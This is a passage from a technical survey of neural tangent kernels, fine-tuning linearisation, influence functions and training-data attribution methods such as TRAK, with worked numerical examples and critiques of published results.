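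The network's advantage over the first two kernels persisted when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, removed momentum, used the whole dataset at every step or trained without early stopping. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024, both above that of the infinite-width kernel. Because the network becomes that kernel as its width grows, its performance must get worse at some width, and they saw this begin at a fixed number of training examples. The initial kernel's error fell towards the infinite-width error as width increased. The network's error was below the infinite-width error, and it first fell and then rose towards it.

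The trained kernel did much better when it was recomputed for each dataset size. For each n, a network was trained on n examples, and its kernel was then fitted to n examples. The kernel's error closely followed the network's across dataset sizes, even when the kernel was fitted to examples that the network had not trained on. This last result is the best answer to the circularity objection among these studies, because it can't come from using the same labels twice.

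To keep matching the network, the kernel has to change as the training set grows. In one experiment, kernels from networks trained on 500 to 1,024,000 examples were each fitted to only 500 examples. The error kept falling as the original network's training set grew. A kernel fixed at one dataset size will therefore fall behind a network trained on a larger one.

The exponents in the last two rows of the table are very low because the kernels' learning curves are nearly flat. A kernel from a network trained on 64,000 examples already reflects most of what can be learned from those examples, so its error is low when fitted to 1,000 examples and only slightly lower when fitted to 10,000. This kernel was more accurate than the one from 16,000 examples at the same number of fitted examples, despite its slightly lower exponent. The result shows that no single kernel can follow the network's learning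 curve, but not that the trained kernels are worse than the initial one.

Vyas and colleagues also disagree with Fort and colleagues about timing. Fort and colleagues describe a short early phase in which the kernel changes quickly, followed by a slower one. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on 64,000 examples, took its kernel at many points during training, and fitted each kernel to all the data. The kernels hardly improved for about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch. After that, their error fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales of error and time, with no sign of a slower phase. As Vyas and colleagues say, the two sets of measurements are compatible. If the error halves between epochs 1 and 4 and halves again between epochs 4 and 16, most of the absolute gain comes early, but the error falls by the same proportion with each doubling of training time. An analyst who stops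 after ten epochs because the kernel seems to have settled will therefore miss later improvements. Kernels from epochs 10 and 32 both had worse exponents than the network.

These results come from two image tasks with two classes each, and Vyas and colleagues claim only that such settings exist. They mainly conclude that a trained kernel describes a network at one dataset size but does not explain why the network improves with more data.

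### Estimating a kernel's test error from its training data

If a kernel predictor behaves like the network, its test error might be predictable with formulas for kernel regression. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested such formulas on kernels from residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, both at initialisation and after pretraining on ImageNet. With N training inputs and ridge α, the generalised cross-validation estimate is

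estimated test error = (training error) / (1 − d(α)/N)²,

where d(α) is the effective dimension, the soft count of modes that the regression uses. A regression that uses nearly as many modes as it has inputs can fit almost anything, so its training error is much too optimistic and needs a large correction. With 1,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 800 and a training error of 0.01, the estimate is 0.01/0.2² = 0.25.

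The estimate was accurate across dataset sizes, ridge strengths and tasks, including cases where the training error was far below the test error. Older bounds, which use the size of the fitted weights, did much worse. For one randomly initialised network, such a bound rose with the number of examples, although the test error fell. Wei and colleagues also found that the pretrained kernels generalised better than the initial ones because the labels aligned better with their leading modes. This better alignment outweighed a less favourable decay of the pretrained kernels' eigenvalues.

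The labels from the new tasks had no influence on these kernels, because the pretraining used ImageNet labels and the output layers were new and random, so the comparison with networks is not circular. Across four pairs of network and dataset, the test error of kernel regression was 1.4 to 6 percentage points higher than that of the same network after further training on the new task. On CIFAR-100, the error was 19.0% for the kernel, 15.9% for the network and 33.9% for linear regression on the last layer's activations. In this case, unlike in most of Long's, using the gradients clearly gave better results than using the last layer's activations alone.

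The formula estimates the kernel regression's test error, not the network's, and it can fail badly if the kernel has already adapted to the labels. In the example of memorised random labels, the effective dimension is about 1 if the other eigenvalues are negligible, so the correction is tiny and the estimate is about the same as the training error, 0.0001. The real test error for random labels of +1 and −1 can't be below 1. To use the formula on a trained kernel, an analyst should fit the kernel regression to labelled examples that weren't used to train the network.

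Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) used the same formula as a training objective in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*. Their kernel alignment risk estimator, KARE, is algebraically identical to generalised cross-validation. They adjusted a network's parameters to minimise this estimate for kernel regression with the network's eNTK, ignoring the network's own outputs. This invites the failure just described, so the held-out results matter. On 121 classification datasets, the kernel trained this way had an average accuracy of 85.45%, only slightly above the 85.13% of the ordinary trained kernel. The network averaged 79.37%. For both kernels, they report the highest held-out accuracy over a grid of settings, so those two figures are somewhat too high.

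The ordinary trained kernel's lead of almost six points over the network is often the attraction of such kernels, but it also means that the two must disagree on at least 5.8% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. Schwab and colleagues also tried adding the kernel's correction to the network's output instead of starting from zero, and this consistently did worse than the kernel alone. They conclude that the network's output is redundant once one has the kernel. That may be right for prediction, but a kernel predictor that beats the network by this much is an imperfect description of it for someone who wants to understand the network.

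### Agreement on individual inputs

Test accuracy was the usual way to judge kernel predictors until *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* argued that it measures the wrong thing, since a classifier can keep the same accuracy while changing which inputs it gets right. The paper's kernel adds up the per-class kernels and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so that every input has similarity 1 with itself:

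K(x, x′) = Σ_c ∇f_c(x)·∇f_c(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖),

where ‖∇f(x)‖² is the sum of ‖∇f_c(x)‖² over the classes. The researchers call it the trace NTK. The kernel predictor gives each class a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs plus a constant, and they fitted the weights by minimising cross-entropy on the network's own training data.

One study compared the trace NTK with several kernels that take less computation, including one built from the last hidden layer, on image and language classifiers. The language classifier was BERT-base, a transformer, trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Across the experiments, the trace NTK had the most consistent rank correlation with the networks' probabilities. The study concludes that such kernel predictors are effective substitutes for the networks they come from.

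Kendall's τ, which compares how the kernel and the network rank inputs by confidence, is closer to what interpretability needs than matching accuracy. But τ could be high simply because some inputs are harder than others. Two networks with nothing in common except the task would both be less confident on a blurred photograph, so their rankings would be correlated too. Comparing the kernel's τ with that of a second network trained from another random seed would show how much of it reflects shared difficulty. τ also avoids a problem with ordinary correlation. If most probabilities are near 0 or 1, ordinary correlation can be high just because the two models agree on which group each input belongs to, even if their orderings within each group are unrelated.

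The October 2026 study of superconducting materials illustrates that similar average errors do not establish that a kernel reproduces a network's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues report an average error in predicted transition temperature of 2.11 degrees for the network, 2.24 degrees for kernel regression with the trained kernel, and 21.7 degrees for regression with the initial kernel. These errors compare each method with the measured temperatures, not with each other. The network and the trained kernel could err in the same direction or in opposite directions on a given compound, so their predictions could differ by anything from 0.13 to 4.35 degrees on average. The root-mean-square errors, 7.20 degrees for the network and 7.61 for the trained kernel, have the same limitation. Kaplan and colleagues do not report how closely the two methods agree on individual compounds.

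The initial kernel's result probably also exaggerates the effect of training. Its average error was 21.7 degrees, whereas predicting zero for every compound would give about 17.5, the average transition temperature. Because a very large ridge makes kernel regression predict almost zero everywhere, a ridge chosen specifically for the initial kernel would have given an error of at most about 17.5 degrees, and possibly much less. The trained kernel would very likely still have a lower error, but the tenfold difference is not a reliable measure of what the network learned.

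A kernel model that matches the network on ordinary inputs may not match it on unusual ones. In Loo and colleagues' experiments on adversarial examples, a linear model using a normally trained network's kernel withstood many attacks that succeeded against the network itself. It is therefore best to measure agreement on the kind of input that the interpretation is about.

### Exact formulas that use the whole training path

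There is a way to write any network trained by gradient descent in terms of its kernels, without approximation. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* cites Domingos (2020) and Bell and colleagues (2023) for the result that such a network is equivalent to a kernel machine whose kernel sums the eNTKs from every step. The basic formula follows directly from the flow equation. Let eᵢ(t) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on training input i, which for squared error is the remaining error rᵢ. The output on any input x changes at the rate −Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ)eᵢ(t), where K_t is the eNTK at time t. Integrating over training gives

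f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt.

A similar formula holds for steps of finite size. The change in the output for x over one step equals the gradient of that output, averaged along the straight line between the old and new parameters, multiplied by the step. Because the step is a sum of training gradients, the change is again a sum of gradient products, one for each training input.

In the three-parameter network that trained on a single input, the similarity between (0, 1) and the training input rises from 0.1 to 1.73 during training. Integrating this similarity over training, weighted by the remaining error at each moment, gives 1.63. Adding the starting output of 0.1 gives exactly the network's prediction of 1.73, whereas regression with the trained kernel gives 0.87.

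The exact formula does not justify using the trained kernel alone, mainly because it weights each kernel by the error at that point in training. For squared error, a network that ends up fitting its data perfectly has no error left at the end, so the trained kernel has no weight in the sum. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that the earlier kernels, which do have weight, differ a lot from it.

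The sum also can't in general be written as a single kernel with fixed weights. Adding up K_t(x, xᵢ) over training gives the path kernel. To recover f(x), one has to multiply it by an average of −eᵢ(t) that counts more heavily the times when K_t(x, xᵢ) was large. Those times depend on x, so the weight on a training example changes with the input, whereas in ordinary kernel regression it is the same for all inputs.

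The formula's exactness is also no evidence that a network resembles a kernel method in any useful sense, because the formula holds for every smooth network trained this way, including one that has memorised random labels. It amounts to a complete record of training, and using it requires the gradients of every training input at every step, while the trained kernel needs only one set of gradients. The formula can still be used to trace the history of a prediction, such as which examples moved it and when, which the trained kernel can't show.

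There are special cases where the trained kernel is sufficient. One is silent alignment, in which the kernel takes its final shape before the outputs change much and afterwards only grows. Another applies to the homogeneous networks from the theory of grokking, whose output scales as the D-th power of their parameters. Suppose such a network trains on squared error with weight decay of strength μ until its parameters stop moving. Setting the equation for the parameters to zero gives

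w = −Jᵀr/μ.

For a homogeneous network, ∇f(x)·w = Df(x). Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x) therefore gives f(x) = −k(x)ᵀr/(Dμ), where k(x) contains the trained kernel's similarities between x and the training inputs. Substituting r = f − y on the training set and solving gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + DμI)⁻¹y.

The network is then exactly kernel regression with its own trained kernel and a ridge of Dμ, however much the kernel changed during training. In the three-parameter example, weight decay would shrink u₂ to zero because the training input gives it no gradient, so the network and the kernel would both predict zero for the input (0, 1).

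The formula also suggests a check for networks that are close to these conditions, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. One can compute kernel regression with a ridge of Dμ, which needs no tuning, and see how the difference from the network's outputs shrinks as training continues. The check does not cover networks whose training stops early, which include most large models, or networks trained with optimisers such as Adam, whose parameters settle under a different condition.

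## Predicting the effects of fine-tuning and of removing training data

A kernel predictor that matches a trained network describes what the network does now. But the eNTK is built from derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, so it should be best at predicting how the outputs respond when the parameters change. People would like to use such predictions to estimate the effect of fine-tuning, which means continuing training on new examples, before doing it. They would also like to estimate what a network would have done without some of its training data.

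For fine-tuning, the prediction is the fixed-kernel formula with the current network as the starting point:

f_new(x) ≈ f(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + αI)⁻¹(y − f).

Here K is the eNTK on the new examples at the current parameters, y contains their labels, f contains the network's current outputs on them, and α is a ridge. The trained three-parameter network outputs 3 for the input (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 1), and its kernel is [[6.8, 2.4], [2.4, 8.2]]. If training continues on the first input alone, with a new target, the kernel predicts that the second output will move 2.4/6.8 ≈ 0.35 times as far as the first.

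| New target for the first input | Predicted second output | Actual second output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 9 | 6.12 | 5.86 |
| −3 | 1.88 | 4.00 |

The kernel's prediction is almost exact for the small change but useless for the reversal. As the first output goes from 3 to −3, the output weight a shrinks and then grows back to its starting size while u₁ changes sign, so the second output ends where it began. The kernel's usefulness for real fine-tuning therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves the network's weights.

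### Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting questions by type and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the model on 16 or 64 examples per class, with five random samples for each setting, and used 512 examples per class in some runs.

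They fine-tuned in two ways. The standard way puts a new output layer on the model. The other adds a prompt, such as "It was" and a blank after a film review, and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. For each, they computed the eNTK at the pretrained weights and fitted a kernel predictor to the same examples, choosing its ridge penalty on validation data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 64 training examples per class, except for duplicate questions, where it gives F1 scores.

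| Task | Kernel, with prompt | Fine-tuning, with prompt | Kernel, no prompt | Fine-tuning, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.2 | 89.7 | 77.7 | 85.6 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 82.6 | 92.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 66.4 | 69.2 | 48.4 | 64.8 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.5 | 77.3 | 50.1 | 61.9 |
| Question type (TREC) | 77.8 | 93.2 | 81.9 | 86.8 |

A suitable prompt nearly closed the gap on the first three tasks. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts for the larger gap on the last two. The prompt for question types was only a colon, and the one for entailment produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". The kernel did better on question types without a prompt.

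"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" gives a theoretical reason why using a prompt should help the linear approximation hold during fine-tuning. It considers pretrained models of increasing width and assumes that a wide enough model solves the prompted task before any fine-tuning. The derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs then goes to zero as width grows, so fine-tuning needs to change the model very little. The paper proves that the linear approximation holds and the gradients stay fixed in this limit, provided that the outputs do not grow with width and that fine-tuning can change them. A new output layer breaks the main assumption, because the model cannot solve a task with a layer that has not yet learned it.

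A more direct test of the theory is to fine-tune the model with Adam and put the resulting weights into the first-order approximation around the pretrained weights. On film reviews, the pretrained model was 79.0% accurate, the approximation 88.6% and the fine-tuned model 89.3%. On SNLI, the figures were 49.8%, 56.9% and 76.9%, so the linear terms accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement.

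The kernel was at least 90% as accurate as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on eight of these fine-tuning consistently behaved as the kernel theory describes. The criteria for this behaviour were lenient, however. The approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to stay below 2, so a kernel could pass even if its entries had nearly tripled.

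Adam needs a different kernel because, early in training with a small learning rate, it moves each parameter by about the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The matching kernel is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)), which is not symmetric and needs an unusual solver. In classifying question types, it reached 21.0% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a symmetric version and 92.6% for fine-tuning with Adam. The sign formula does not cover long training. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

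### Low-rank adapters and larger models

Most people who fine-tune large models now train only small additions to the weights. The common method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, for a small rank r. W stays fixed, B starts with random entries, and A starts at zero. If G is the gradient of an output with respect to W, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is zero because A is zero. LoRA's initial kernel is therefore the inner product of random projections of the full gradients. Malladi and colleagues prove that this kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning when the rank is large enough, so the two methods should give similar results wherever the kernel description holds. Typical ranks are not that large. At rank 8, the projection typically changes the squared length of a gradient from a single layer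 and token by about 50%, although these errors partly average out over many layers.

Does fine-tuning with LoRA stay close to a linearised model? Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty of strength λ that pulls the parameters towards their pretrained values. They proved a bound on the gap between the network and its linearisation, then measured the gap on RoBERTa-base. These are their results for film reviews:

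| λ | Distance the parameters moved | KL divergence from the linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The table only partly supports their conclusion that the penalty brings the two models together with almost no loss of accuracy. With λ = 0.5, the parameters moved less than a third as far, but the divergence did not fall. It fell clearly only with the strongest penalty, which reduced accuracy, and even 0.32 is large for a task with two classes. For comparison, the divergence between a 99% prediction and a 55% prediction is 0.54.

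The kernel may still be useful for ranking datasets by their accuracy after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it on 32 examples per dataset and took the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small ridge to both. For one choice of layers, the ratios on four datasets were 2,320, 451, 39 and 9.6, and the accuracies after fine-tuning were 73.3%, 83.6%, 88.2% and 89.5%. Accuracy rose as the ratio fell, as predicted. On the slowest dataset, computing the kernel took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. But four datasets are a small sample, and the ratio was little help in choosing which layers to train. On film reviews from IMDb, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on the layers chosen, while accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.6%.

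Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, used the kernel to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. They gave each token position its own kernel and found that the sum of each kernel's eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times its largest eigenvalue, in models up to LLaMA-3-8B. In a left-to-right model, later positions have access to more of the text, and under the paper's assumptions their kernels can fit everything the earlier ones can. Kowsher and Chen therefore backpropagated only through the last 100 to 500 positions. This matched or beat full fine-tuning in nearly all settings and used up to 19% less GPU memory.

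Kowsher and Chen's evidence that LLaMA-3-8B stays in the lazy regime is that its weights drifted by less than 0.011 on average in every parameter group. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with a linearised model, because tiny changes to eight billion parameters can add up to a large change in the function. They call the kernel analysis a design model instead of an exact description, which seems right. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) similarly builds its adapters on the linear approximation at the pretrained weights.

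### From removing an example to a Fisher kernel

To know for certain how removing training data affects a network, one has to retrain it without that data. People therefore estimate the effect with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose the parameters w minimise the summed training loss, and let gᵢ be the loss gradient for example i. Reduce the weight of example j from 1 to 1 − ε. At the new minimum,

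Σᵢ gᵢ(w) − ε gⱼ(w) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dw/dε) = gⱼ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss. Removing the example means going to ε = 1. If the response stays linear all the way, the parameters move by H⁻¹gⱼ, and the output on an input x changes by

∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹gⱼ.

For squared error, gⱼ = rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), where rⱼ is the remaining error on example j. In a large network H is too big to invert and may have negative eigenvalues, so the usual substitute is JᵀJ + δI, the Fisher matrix with damping δ. The estimate becomes

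change in f(x) ≈ rⱼ · ∇f(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ + δI)⁻¹∇f(xⱼ),

which is the error on example j times the damped Fisher kernel between xⱼ and x. An example is influential if the network still has an error on it and the kernel finds it similar to x. Since the inverse shrinks the leading directions most, influential examples are often those that share an unusual gradient direction with x, and a map of the top eigenmodes may not reveal them.

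A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows how accurate the prediction is under otherwise ideal conditions. Fitting the examples (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) by least squares gives w = 7/6. The table shows the model's output at x = 1 when one example is removed.

| Removed example | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.028 | +0.033 |
| (1, 2) | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| (2, 2) | +0.111 | +0.333 |

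The estimate always has the right sign, but for (2, 2) it is only a third of the true value, because that example supplies two thirds of H. In a linear model, dividing the estimate by one minus the example's share of H corrects this exactly.

### TRAK

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, turns the formula into a method for large networks. "After kernel" is another name for the trained kernel. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe the following procedure for a classifier:

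1. Take the log-odds of the correct class, f = ln(p/(1 − p)), as the network's output, where p is that class's probability. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so a task with many classes becomes a single yes-or-no logistic regression.
2. Replace the network with its first-order approximation at the final parameters. Each example is now represented by its gradient.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to k numbers, φ, and stack the shortened training gradients as the rows of a table Φ.
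4. Give training example i the score φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the input x.
5. Do this for several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Average the kernel part and the (1 − pᵢ) part separately, then multiply the averages.
6. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the small ones to zero, since a prediction usually depends on few training examples.

The factor (1 − pᵢ)φᵢ is the projected loss gradient with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that the example raises the output. Park and colleagues left out the correction for an example's own share and the p(1 − p) weights in the curvature because neither made much difference. The method has no damping constant, but keeping k well below the number of examples has a similar effect. If k were too large, the inverse would cancel the kernel, as it does in the undamped Fisher kernel.

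*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* assigns credit to training examples more simply, by splitting the output of a fitted kernel predictor into one term per example. A term does not measure the effect of removing its example, because refitting without that example would change the weights on all the others.

### Scoring the estimates against retrained models

Park and colleagues also proposed the test that most later work uses, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One trains a new model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. For a given test input, the method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over test inputs.

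Suppose a method gives the training examples A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, 0 and −1.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 2.0 |
| A, C | 3 | 0.9 |
| B, D | 0 | 1.1 |
| C, D | −1 | 0.2 |

The method ranks the middle two subsets in the wrong order. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Multiplying every attribution score by ten would leave the LDS unchanged, so a method can have a high LDS and still get the size of an effect wrong.

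In the original tests of TRAK, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to average out chance differences between runs. On CIFAR-10 and on a question-answering task for BERT, TRAK performed about as well as a method that fits its scores directly to thousands of retrained models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

*MAGIC* (2025) does much better by differentiating the trained model's output with respect to each example's weight through the entire training run. Its LDS is close to 1 when 1% of the data is removed, whereas the baselines often stay below 0.4, but it falls when 20% is removed. Because the derivative is exact, the remaining error must come from assuming that the output changes linearly with the example weights.

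Predictions made by adding up scores cannot capture interactions between groups of training data, however accurately the derivatives are computed. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives the example of four groups where the model succeeds only if it sees group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. The groups play equivalent roles, so they get equal scores. Every pair of groups therefore gets the same predicted output, even though the model succeeds with groups 1 and 3 and fails with groups 1 and 2.

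### A Bayesian score for sets of examples

One way around this is to score whole sets. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, treat the trained kernel as the covariance of a random function observed with noise of variance σ². Before any data, the variance of the function at x is K(x, x). After observing the training inputs D it falls to

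v = K(x, x) − k_D(x)ᵀ(K_D + σ²I)⁻¹k_D(x).

The score of a set of training examples is the information about f(x) that removing it would lose, ½ ln(v without the set / v with it), where v is the posterior variance of f(x). Suppose K(x, x) = 1, the noise variance σ² is 0.1, and the only relevant training data are two exact copies of x. Removing one copy loses only 0.32 units of information, because the other remains. Removing both loses 1.52, so adding the individual scores would greatly underestimate the loss. The score doesn't depend on the labels, so it shows which examples reduced the uncertainty about f(x) but not whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

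In their main test, Tailor and colleagues removed the highest-scoring training examples with the same label as a test input, retrained the network, and checked whether it now got that input wrong. They did not report an LDS. On small images of clothing, removing the examples chosen by their scores caused the most errors. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was almost as good, and on a language task with BERT, an influence function with a Kronecker-factored Fisher matrix (EK-FAC) was better when they removed few examples.

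In another test, they put a small pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels. Their method's top 50 examples contained all 50 of the planted images responsible for an error, while TRAK found 0.9% and EK-FAC 5.8%. But similarity of last-layer activations alone found 98.5%, so using gradients added little in this test.

They also trained new networks on only the 500 images that each method ranked highest for a set of test images. Networks trained on the images chosen by a variant of their method, which measures the information gained from a set, reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random choice and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of TRAK's deficit came from picking too many images of some classes.

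### Language models

Scores for language models are still low, and researchers often use other tests because retraining takes a lot of compute. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on 100 random halves of a text collection. The paper's method estimates influence from random changes to the parameters, much as the loss kernel does. It reached an LDS of 0.11 only after a wide search over its settings.

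To learn why attribution methods fail, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. A simple search for shared words did well throughout, since the invented names were unique.

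Part of the decline may be correct behaviour. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that predicts the effect of single removals should give each a tiny score. But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in how the cross-entropy gradient weights tokens. A token's gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of its negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a token predicted with 99% confidence gets a fiftieth of the weight of one predicted with 50%. The few tokens that state the fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so the rest of the document outweighs them. On a dataset with 50 documents per fact, a plain gradient product found 1% of the right documents. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, dropping the factor 1 − p raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to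 100%. On a different benchmark, dropping 1 − p improved predictions of what retrained models do by a factor of up to 4.9.

*Under the Influence* (2026) compares language models with counterparts trained on data filtered to remove the relevant examples. On one set of grammar questions, about words such as "any", the full model's accuracy was 73.1% and the filtered model's was 67.7%. On another set, both scored 57.7%, so there was no difference in accuracy for an attribution method to explain. Based only on questions that the full model had learned and the filtered one had not, the paper concludes that influence scores track what a model learned from the data.

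### Where the estimates go wrong

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but large networks rarely reach one. If a constant push of size 1 acts along a direction of curvature λ for a training time t, the parameter moves by (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, whereas the undamped formula gives 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 and t = 10, the parameter moves by 9.5 and the formula gives 100, which overstates the effect about tenfold. Adding a damping term of 1/t to λ gives 9.1, which is one reason damping often helps even when the matrix is invertible.

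The opposite problem occurs with examples that the network fits perfectly. Their loss gradients are zero, so their estimated influence is also zero, even though removing them may well change the network's predictions. TRAK partly avoids this by averaging over models trained on subsets of the data, since some subsets leave out the example and models trained on them predict it less confidently.

The choice of damping can also change which training example has the most influence. Suppose the gradients of example A and the test input have components whose product is 10 in a direction of curvature 100, while for example B the product is 1 in a direction of curvature 1. With damping δ = 1, the influences of A and B are 0.10 and 0.50. With δ = 10 they are equal, and with δ = 100 they are 0.05 and 0.01. Tailor and colleagues tuned σ², which plays the same role in their method, over twelve orders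 of magnitude.

Estimates also depend on the training run. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave quite differently, and scores for the training examples cannot explain a difference caused by the seed. Averaging over runs solves this problem for questions about the training method in general, but it helps less in explaining why a particular network made a particular mistake.

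The most basic limit on these predictions is the size of the change, as in the fine-tuning example. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) examines the assumptions behind influence functions and finds that most problems with them can be fixed. The exception is that the parameters of the original and altered training runs diverge, so the prediction becomes less accurate as training continues, even without randomness.

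### What influence functions do predict

Influence functions have a defence against these criticisms. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), they often agree poorly with retraining but agree well with the answer to another question. Starting from the finished network, suppose one raises the loss on example j while keeping the outputs on the training data and the parameters close to their present values. For squared error, this means minimising

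½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − f(xᵢ; w*))² − Lⱼ(w) + ½δ‖w − w*‖²,

where w* contains the current parameters and Lⱼ is the loss on example j. Replacing f and Lⱼ by their first-order approximations and setting the derivative to zero gives

w − w* = (JᵀJ + δI)⁻¹gⱼ,

which is exactly the damped influence formula. The current outputs have taken the place of the labels, so the network need not have converged. The damping is part of the question, because it sets how far the parameters may move.

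This is much closer to fine-tuning than to retraining, and it is good enough for finding mislabelled examples or deciding which examples to train on further. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* found that a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples could correct wrong predictions. But whether a model would have produced a certain sentence without a certain book in its training data is a question about retraining, and the defence gives no reason to trust the estimate for that question.
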